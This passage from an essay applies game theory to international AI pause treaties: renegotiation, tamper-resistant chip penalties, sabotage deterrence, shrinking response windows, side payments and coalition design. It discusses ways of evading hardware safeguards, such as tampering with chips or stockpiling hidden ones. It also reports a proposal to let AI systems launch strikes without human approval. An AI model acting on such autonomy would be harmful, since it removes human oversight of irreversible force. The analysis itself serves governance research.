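In *Implementation and Renegotiation*, Maskin and Moore (1999) apply the same condition to the outcomes that emerge after the parties renegotiate. One of their examples can be adapted to the pause. Suppose the follower wants to extend the pause if the models are dangerous and end it if they are safe, while the leader always wants to extend it. Without renegotiation, the treaty could let the follower decide. But if the follower ended the pause when the models were dangerous, both states would be worse off, and the leader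 might offer it advanced chips to extend the pause after all. A follower that expected this offer would end the pause to get it. Maskin and Moore prove that if renegotiation always goes this way, no mechanism can achieve the intended result.

With only two parties, it is also hard to tell who is lying. If two states give contradictory reports, the mechanism needs an outcome that would hurt whichever one lied. Renegotiation makes such outcomes scarce, because the states will replace any outcome that is bad for both. A third party that knew the facts would help, since two matching reports could expose a single liar.

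Maskin and Moore also show how renegotiation discourages investment. Suppose one government could spend 6 on a monitoring system that would raise an agreement's value to the other government from 10 to 20. No outsider can verify whether it made the investment, and the two governments split any gains from renegotiation equally. If both care only about average payoffs, the investor can get back at most 5 under any contract, which is less than the 6 it would spend, so it doesn't build the system.

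They find that more can be enforced when the parties dislike risk, because a contract can then punish a violation with a lottery drawn too quickly for the parties to renegotiate first. Their results apply to facts that all the parties know and no outsider can verify, so they do not show what happens when each state's type is hidden from the others.

### Penalties built into chips

Automatic penalties might achieve the same thing by taking effect before anyone could forgive the offender. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding a security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. An agreement could then use these processors to block any training run above a cap instead of punishing the run afterwards.

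Whether such a rule survives renegotiation depends on who can change it. If both states must approve a change, neither can lift the cap alone, but they can lift it together. A rule that shut down both states' chips after a violation would be as easy to cancel as a threat to race. A rule that slowed only the offender's chips would be more credible, because the victim could veto its removal and would lose nothing by doing so. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a supermajority of states approve changes. This would stop two powers from cancelling a penalty between themselves, but only if they agreed to let other governments control their chips.

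The designer of the processor might also be able to switch chips off. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could exploit a flaw in the licensing system to restrict another bloc's chips. To prevent this, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then use a secret weakness in its own processor to evade the rules. But a malfunction or deliberate mismatch could still disable honest users' chips, and both blocs would have to trust the enclosure.

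A state with physical possession of the chips could try to tamper with them or corrupt the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing about one finished device in a thousand. Testing at that rate would have a 63% chance of including at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000, but only about a 10% chance for a batch of 100. A state would need many compromised chips to train a forbidden model, but a single one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. A state could also avoid the restrictions by secretly making or stockpiling ordinary chips.

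Aarne and Petrie assume that states could deter such attacks by retaliating once they detected them. The chips would make cheating slower and easier to notice, but someone would still have to punish a government that broke the locks.

### Threats to disable a rival's project

States could retaliate through sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that a state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The methods range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They think this deterrence already exists between the leading powers, and it requires no treaty.

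In the monitored-pause example, suppose sabotage would stop a breakout and return both states to the pause. The victim of the breakout would get 2.5 minus its losses from attacking, compared with 1.0 from racing, so its threat to attack is credible if those losses are below 1.5. They include the risk that the target retaliates. Between nuclear powers, the losses could easily exceed 1.5, especially if one struck the other's territory. A covert cyberattack would be less likely to start a war, but the target might repair the damage within weeks.

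Renegotiation again softens the penalty. A state caught running a secret project could offer to stop, which would spare its rival the cost and danger of an attack. The state would then lose only what it had spent on the project. If the rival stopped 90% of breakouts in time, a loss of 0.08 would be enough to deter them. If it stopped only 32%, the share that monitors catch in Gan's example, the loss would have to be about 1.5, as much as the loss from falling back into a race. Sabotage can therefore deter breakouts without a harsh punishment, but only if states can detect and stop nearly all of them.

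The target can do a good deal to prevent sabotage, such as burying its data centres or threatening a military response to any interference. Scattering its sites and using more efficient methods would hamper monitors and also leave a saboteur with little to attack. States that expected sabotage would have reason to take these precautions even if they did not plan to cheat, and doing so would make an agreed pause harder to monitor.

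## How long could a monitored pause last?

A pause can become harder to enforce even if both states comply. Their models stay as they are, but their stocks of AI chips keep growing, so a state that breaks out later can advance faster. In the monitored-pause example, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout eventually costs more than the pause is worth to the states, and they stop paying for the monitoring.

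### Why the response window shrinks

A follower can catch a leader that has stopped in two ways. It can do its own research, and it can pick up knowledge that the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Suppose the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a to its capability each month, while diffusion closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. Diffusion is fast at first and fades as the gap closes, which leaves the last stretch to the follower's own research. If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

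T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of the speed of diffusion to the speed of the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month and u is 3.9, the follower catches up in ln(1 + 3.9)/0.133, or about 12 months. It would need only six months at its initial speed, but diffusion slows as the gap shrinks.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that four times as much of it makes research twice as fast. The follower's own research would run twice as fast after a year of pausing and four times as fast after two years. Putting 2a and 4a into the formula cuts the catch-up time to about 8.1 and 5.1 months. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives catch-up times of 12.0 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 after 12 months and 5.74 after 24. The gap between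 the two states' AI models is the same on all three dates, so comparing them would not reveal that the response window had halved.

### When the states stop paying

Monitors must produce findings more often when there is less time to respond to a breakout. Deterring a breakout takes 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the response window in months, and neither state will accept more than 0.0556 findings a month. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, a minimum that Gan calls the critical window.

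| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each state. The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9, and after that date states reviewing the agreement could no longer keep it going. Monitors could still deter a breakout, but both states would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

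The date moves a good deal when Gan changes one input at a time:

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's simulations, it reduces the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying the same reduction to the 10% risk in the example shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The benefit would remain even if the unit cost of monitoring rose by up to 27%.

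With cheap monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a secret advance could overtake it. By the same reasoning, a pause due to end by about month 26 (18.9 + 6.9) could run its full course even at the original monitoring cost, although Gan does not work out what a follower would gain by narrowing the gap in the final months. An agreement without a fixed end date would lack this protection. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that which conditions should determine when states relax the limits remains unclear.

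These dates depend on the example's illustrative payoffs. The calculation also treats each review as a separate game and assumes that the pause will hold to the end, which makes complying worth 2.5. States that expected a later collapse would have less to lose by cheating now. Suppose each state thinks the pause might still turn into a race worth 1.0 even if all of them comply now. With the other payoffs unchanged, the agreement could not start if they put the chance of this above about 16%, and it would fail at month 12 if they put it above about 6%. An agreement that everyone expects to fail at month 19 could therefore fail much sooner. Gan argues that renewal can have the opposite effect, because states with more future cooperation to lose may find it easier to cooperate. Which effect is stronger would depend on whether the states had a credible plan for what follows the pause.

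False alarms, which Gan leaves out, also accumulate. If monitors wrongly accused each state once every 100 months on average, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 32% by month 19 and 70% within five years.

### Rivals that are more alike

A follower that relies on its own research is harder to hold off than one that relies on diffusion, because own research does not fade as the gap closes and it speeds up as computing power grows. Gan varies the mix while keeping the follower six months behind, and then considers rivals with equal capability:

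| Position of the rivals | Window at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| Follower gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower gets 61% from diffusion | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| Follower gets 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's computing power and no diffusion | 4.4 | Never supportable |
| Equal capability, any lead is decisive | 0 | Never supportable |
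| Equal capability, six months' progress is decisive | 6.0 | Never supportable |
| Equal capability, 12 months' progress is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal capability, 18 months' progress is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

When two states are equally advanced, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. If any lead is decisive, the other state has no time to respond, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. An agreement is possible only if a lead must be substantial before it is worth much, because the other state can then respond while the cheater is still building its lead.

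The main example also depends on what counts as decisive, because Gan treats the paused leader as having lost its position once it is overtaken. In the simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months. But the leader then restarts and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The breakout benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it before the leader recovers. A government that cared only about being first to build such AI would have much less reason to cheat than the example implies.

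If the follower's time to respond to a breakout by the leader also shrinks as computing power grows, instead of staying at 12 months, the last date at which the pause can be supported moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. That date also comes earlier if the follower expects to get less than half of the control in a race.

### An opening date

In Gan's scenario with an 80% risk of catastrophe in a race, the agreement can be self-enforcing for only about four months. Before month 6.1, the leader's threat to restart is not credible, so the pause would have to depend on trust or on some penalty other than a race. By month 10.4, the response window is too short.

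A milder scenario, in which racing carries a 28% risk, does no better. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but avoiding the race is worth less, so the agreement can be supported only through month 0.1, or through month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

### How fast computing power is growing

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, less than the fourfold growth Gan assumes. The capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

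Other measures are closer to Gan's rate. The record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as raw computing power. If AI agents do much of the research in a secret project, growth in that capacity may be the better guide to how quickly the response window would shrink.

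Solving Gan's equations again with slower growth, and with the other inputs unchanged, gives roughly these results:

| Computing power doubles every | Last month, follower six months behind | Last month, equal rivals (12 months' progress at the original pace is decisive) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 19 | 12 |
| 9 months | 30 | 20 |
| 12 months | 42 | 28 |
| 18 months | 65 | 44 |
| 36 months | 134 | 92 |
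| No growth | No closing date | No closing date |

A cap on the growth of computing power could therefore extend a pause more than halving the cost of monitoring would. If the stock of chips stopped growing, the window would stop shrinking. Gan takes the growth rate as given, but governments choose how many chips to buy, and a pause might lead them to buy more in case their rival broke out. The figures also hold only if a state that breaks out cannot quickly add chips beyond the cap.

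### How far behind China is

Gan's six-month lag fits the available evidence. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have lagged closed ones by four months on average, but this is an indirect measure because it compares ways of releasing models, not countries. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) describes a Stanford report that found a 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models, though a gap in test scores does not show how many months it would take to close.

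It is harder to establish how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. Gan's main example assumes that the follower's own research moves at the speed that 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. China probably has more than that. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China had a tenth of America's computing power and used it equally well, its own research would run at 32% of the American speed under Gan's square-root rule. That lies between Gan's cases with 61% and 41% diffusion, and would bring the last supportable month forward from month 18.9 to about month 6.

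### Plan A's five-year pause

In July 2026 AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In Gan's summary, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. They declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips, train models only in audited data centres and make their research transparent.

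A five-year pause would have to pass Gan's test until about month 53, when the scheduled restart would be close enough to protect the leader. It fails by a wide margin at Gan's growth rate, but Plan A projects slower growth during the pause. Its supplement, which Tom Davidson quotes in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, projects that computing power will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 26% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040, which means doubling every 12 to 36 months. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the pause would pass if one country were clearly behind and fail if the two were equal.

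Plan A would make the United States and China more equal. China's share of the world's computing power would rise from 8% before the deal to 20% in 2040, while America's would fall from 80% to 35%, and companies would have to publish their algorithms. Between equal rivals, the pause is incentive compatible only if computing power takes at least about 21 months to double.

Even that assumes a 12-month response window when the pause begins, which is doubtful after several years of rapid chip production. Davidson's main worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make such an explosion about five times faster. Computing power in the plan grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year before this growth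 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. With a two-week window, the monitored-pause example would require about 0.8 findings a month, 14 times what the states would pay for.

Plan A tries to compensate for the short window with a very fast penalty, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China would put its own in Canada on the same terms. A state that detected a breakout would destroy the other's data centres. Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect a violation within days, or that the victim would carry out the attack. The victim would expect to lose its own data centres in return, so it might prefer to overlook the breach and race, which is the problem of forgiveness again. The decision would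 also fall to whoever was in office then. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval, which would make the threat more credible but leave nobody able to stop a strike based on a false alarm.

### Freezing chips instead of software

Davidson leans towards starting with the opposite approach, with states banning new chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. This would stop a build-up of chips from shrinking the response window. It would also be easier to reverse, since states could add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. *Additional research for Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, accepts that limiting computing power would be easier to enforce than limiting algorithms.

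There are still good reasons for Plan A's choice. With plenty of computing power, developers can use very large models that reason in text people can read. Getting the same ability from fewer chips may require models with unreadable reasoning, which are harder to make safe. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but sympathises with the plan as a whole.

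New methods could also make breakouts faster, even under a freeze on chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues therefore propose prohibiting dangerous research as well in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). They believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that more capable AI or new ways of developing AI could weaken the agreement. Plan A has a similar weakness, because companies could keep discovering algorithms that the treaty body then forbids them to use. A state that broke out could use them all almost at once.

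Hidden chips would matter more under a freeze, because growth in the declared stock would no longer reduce their share of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power at the time. Plan A estimates that a Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could hide 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation.

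## Can payments and shared benefits bring states in?

Inspectors can't measure how much a government wants to avoid an accident, even if they can count its chips. A government that cares a great deal may understate its concern so that others take on more of the safety burden. It may also stay out of an agreement and still benefit from the members' safety measures. Payments can help with both problems, but the gains from an agreement are sometimes too small to fund them.

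### Sharing the cost of a safety programme

Suppose two states consider a joint safety programme that costs 1. Each privately values it at either 0.3 or 0.8, with equal probability. The programme is worth its cost unless both values are low, so it should go ahead three times in four, at an expected cost of 0.75.

| | Low-value state | High-value state |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the programme if honest | 50% | 100% |
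| Expected benefit | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Highest expected payment | 0.15 | 0.55 |

A low-value state will pay at most its expected benefit of 0.15. A high-value state that posed as a low-value one would also pay only 0.15, and would still get the programme half the time, which is worth 0.40 to it. Lying would therefore leave it with a net gain of 0.25. It will be honest only if that leaves it at least as well off, so it will pay at most 0.55.

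Each state therefore pays 0.35 on average, so the two together pay 0.70. That is 0.05 less than the programme costs, even though its benefits to them would exceed its cost by 0.20 on average. By the revelation principle, no other negotiating procedure would raise more.

An outside subsidy of 0.05 would close the gap. Larger subsidies may be politically infeasible, as Liu (2021) points out about paying states to keep the peace in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*. Without a subsidy, the states must sometimes skip a worthwhile programme. Their best option is to cancel it in a quarter of the cases where only one of them values it highly. Each cancellation saves the full cost of 1 and reduces what they can collect by only 0.6. It also wastes little, because the programme is worth just 0.1 more than it costs in those cases.

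Shared benefits could replace a subsidy. If the programme also produced research tools worth an extra 0.034 to each state, the two states could fund it themselves.

### Payments that balance

*Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) shows how to get honest reports without outside money. Its scheme, now called the expected-externality mechanism, pays each state what its report is worth to the others on average.

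Suppose the two states split the programme's cost equally, and the programme then gives a high-value state a net gain of 0.3 and a low-value state a net loss of 0.2. If a state reports a high value, the programme is certain to go ahead, which is worth 0.05 to its rival on average. If it reports a low value, the programme goes ahead only when the rival wants it, which is worth 0.15 to the rival on average. The rival pays the state that average value, and the payments always balance because each state pays the other. Neither state can change what it owes by lying, because the amount depends on the other's report.

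| True value | Expected payoff from reporting "low" | Expected payoff from reporting "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Both types do best by reporting their values honestly, but a low-value state expects to lose 0.05 by joining and would rather stay out. Different payments could reduce that loss to 0.025 but not eliminate it. Before the states know their own values, each expects to gain 0.10, so both would sign. A state that later found its value was low would want to leave.

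The payments also depend on what each state believes about the other, and these assume that high and low values are equally likely. If a high-value state thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to have a high value too, it would report a low value and rely on the rival to support the programme. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Regional externalities and efficient decentralization under incomplete information* applies the same approach to regions whose decisions affect one another, which is closer to the situation of states with risky AI projects.

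### Buying a rival's restraint

A state could also pay its rival to stop a dangerous project. The rival privately knows what continuing is worth to it, and the payer privately knows what stopping the project is worth. This is the problem of a seller and a buyer. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary procedure can bring about every worthwhile trade without a subsidy if:

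- the two values are independent;
- each value can fall anywhere within a range;
- the two ranges overlap.

If both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the subsidy must be at least 1/6, which is also the average gain from making every worthwhile trade. A sponsor would therefore have to spend at least as much as the trades were worth.

Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range of possible values. One such procedure has each side name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible gains.

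Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem has exceptions. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, they can make every worthwhile trade at a fixed price of 2. The theorem also assumes that the value each side places on extra money doesn't depend on the outcome, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade is sometimes possible without this assumption.

Another exception may apply to AI. Governments see much of the same evidence about accidents, so their levels of concern probably rise and fall together. An agreement could then use each state's report to check the other's. In the safety programme, suppose the two states' values match 60% of the time. A state that reports a low value could receive 0.16 if its rival does the same and pay 0.24 if its rival reports a high value. On average, an honest low-value state would break even, while a high-value state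 that reported a low value would lose 0.08, enough to close the funding gap. But a low-value state whose rival reported a high value could owe 0.54 for a programme worth 0.3 to it, and would have good reason to refuse.

All these schemes need a neutral party to set the terms. *Peace Through Side Payments* (Lu, Lu and Riis, 2026) studies what happens when one rival proposes the payment. If the two don't agree, they enter a contest in which both spend resources competing and only one wins, much like a winner-takes-all race.

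In Lu and Riis's model, when a state offers its rival money to withdraw, a range of amounts can bring peace, but the peace is never secure because a proposer that values the prize highly is always tempted to offer a little less. When the state instead asks to be paid to withdraw, peace can be secure, but only if it asks for the lowest value that the prize might have for the rival. Asking for less would give up money that every type of rival would have paid. In earlier work, a neutral mediator can secure peace at a range of amounts because, unlike a self-interested proposer, it gains nothing by lowering the offer.

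In the model, withdrawal is also final. In practice, a state paid to stop an AI project could restart it, or spend the money on a secret one. Its rival could pay an instalment after each clean inspection, but the deal would then depend on how well monitoring detects violations.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) notes that international agreements cover connected areas of policy. A state could therefore offer lower tariffs or access to technology instead of cash.

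### More states, more free riders

Raising money for safety gets harder as more states take part. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that when a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's consent, under mild conditions, the chance of approving a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the number of participants grows. In one of its examples, this happens even though everyone knows that approval would be best.

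Suppose the safety programme costs 0.5 for each state that takes part, and each state's value is still 0.3 or 0.8. If the programme goes ahead whenever it is worthwhile, two states can cover 93% of its expected cost. Twelve can cover about 70%, and a very large group only about 60%. In a large group, one state's report hardly affects the decision, so reporting a high value mainly raises what that state pays.

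In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues similarly describe AI safety as something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it, so states and companies may invest too little. They add that great powers may form a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from safety to provide it whatever others do. This favours starting with the United States and China instead of a conference of all nations, although Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers acting separately could still drive a race.

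A coalition is *internally stable* if no member would do better by leaving, and *externally stable* if no outsider would do better by joining. In the earlier example of ten states, cooperating costs a state 3.5 and brings every state a benefit of 1. A member that leaves saves 3.5 and loses 1, so without penalties every member would do better by leaving.

A minimum-participation clause, which brings a treaty into force only once enough states have joined, can keep some states in. If the minimum is four and four states join, each member gets 0.5 and would get nothing if it left, because the treaty would lapse. The other six states stay out and get 4 each. A minimum of ten could in principle bring in all ten states, with a payoff of 6.5 each. But if one state refused, the other nine could still get 5.5 each by going ahead without it, so they would be tempted to waive the clause, which would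 give the holdout 9.

A benefit reserved for members is more reliable. If members received something worth more than 2.5 that outsiders could not get, every state would want to join, regardless of how many others did. Two AI proposals use chips as this kind of benefit.

### The US–China coalition

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence prematurely, propose a coalition that needs nearly worldwide membership. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor might catch up within a couple of years.

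Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, members could keep making and using AI chips as long as inspectors can monitor them. Members could normally buy chips from one another, but would not normally sell chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, which weakens the incentive to join, though Scher and colleagues say members could end this access too.

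The draft also makes staying out more dangerous. Members may impose sanctions on any state that works towards superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. These terms would help keep members in, but a government unsure how much it will value the treaty later may hesitate to sign one that is so hard to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

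The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. Together they could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, so those members would be accepting limits that two rivals could later change. Scher and colleagues reply that a small council can respond quickly and could admit other powerful states. The council must also agree unanimously to inspect a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft treaty partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification and letting any member act alone on credible evidence.

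Access to chips would do little to attract the United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most. The United States already has the chips and, as Scher and colleagues concede, would give up its lead by joining. They rely instead on fear of catastrophe. They accept that neither government was worried enough to stop in mid-2025, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders who understood the danger. They also suggest starting with less demanding steps, such as joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs. Those steps might build trust, but they would not compensate a government that expected to win the AI race and doubted the danger.

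### Trading chips for regulation

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a narrower exchange. A country could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency found that it regulated advanced AI properly. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept safeguards.

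Chips suit this purpose because they go out of date within a few years, so an importer needs a steady supply, and exporters can stop selling if it relaxes its safety rules. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the critical steps of production, so a handful of governments could run the scheme. They would have reason to refuse chips to a "compute haven" that attracted companies with lax rules, as tax havens do with low taxes. They would not need to know how much an importer cares about safety, because even a government that cares only about chips would comply to get them.

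Belfield discusses three objections to this scheme: that restrictions encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, that they divide the world into states that are allowed to have a technology and states that are not, and that they could antagonise China. The reply to all three is that American export controls already restrict chips, and the scheme would at least give excluded countries a way to regain access.

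In 2024 Belfield judged that smuggling was fairly minor, but Epoch AI's later estimates of smuggling into China weaken that judgment. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. In that case, the exchange would work best on countries that depend on imported chips and would do little to restrain the two leading powers.

Rewarding members with chips also gives them more capacity for a breakout. Scher and colleagues are particularly cautious about chipmaking equipment. They would require the council's approval to sell it, even between members. Otherwise a state could join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

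### What governments know and whom they serve

Payments and chips can influence a government only through what it knows and wants. Belfield notes that, until recently, governments learned about the most advanced new models only when companies announced them or chose to notify governments. Scher and colleagues list improving company reporting among the steps governments could take immediately.

A government may therefore make a false declaration in good faith. In the earlier inspection example, inspectors who check a false declaration expose it 80% of the time, and the penalty is 4. If they check every declaration, and there is a 5% chance that a company has secretly exceeded the cap, an honest government faces an expected penalty of 0.16. This gives the government a reason to watch its companies more closely, but also makes the treaty less attractive to sign. Belfield would use chips as the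 incentive at home too, letting companies build large clusters only if they accept oversight of their training runs.

Leaders may also want something different from their citizens. Liu models leaders who bear a larger or smaller share of the costs of war than their citizens. Suppose the strongest type of each state expects a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 1, and war would cost its citizens 0.15. Citizens on each side would accept 0.45, for a total of 0.90, so a settlement is possible. If war would cost the leaders only a third as much, each leader demands 0.55, for a total of 1.10, which is more than the prize is worth. In Liu's formula, which weighs the demands of leaders and citizens, a guaranteed settlement is then possible only if leaders have no more than half the weight.

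In an AI race, a leader might similarly gain prestige from winning while citizens lost their jobs. Leaders' and citizens' interests should differ less when a catastrophe would kill both, provided that the leaders believed in the danger.

Public pressure does not necessarily make leaders more honest. Liu finds that the threat of punishment at home for backing down in a crisis does not affect whether a guaranteed settlement is possible. As in the division example, guaranteeing peace removes the deterrent to bluffing. Liu thinks the threat of punishment at home can still discourage leaders from bluffing when some risk of conflict remains.
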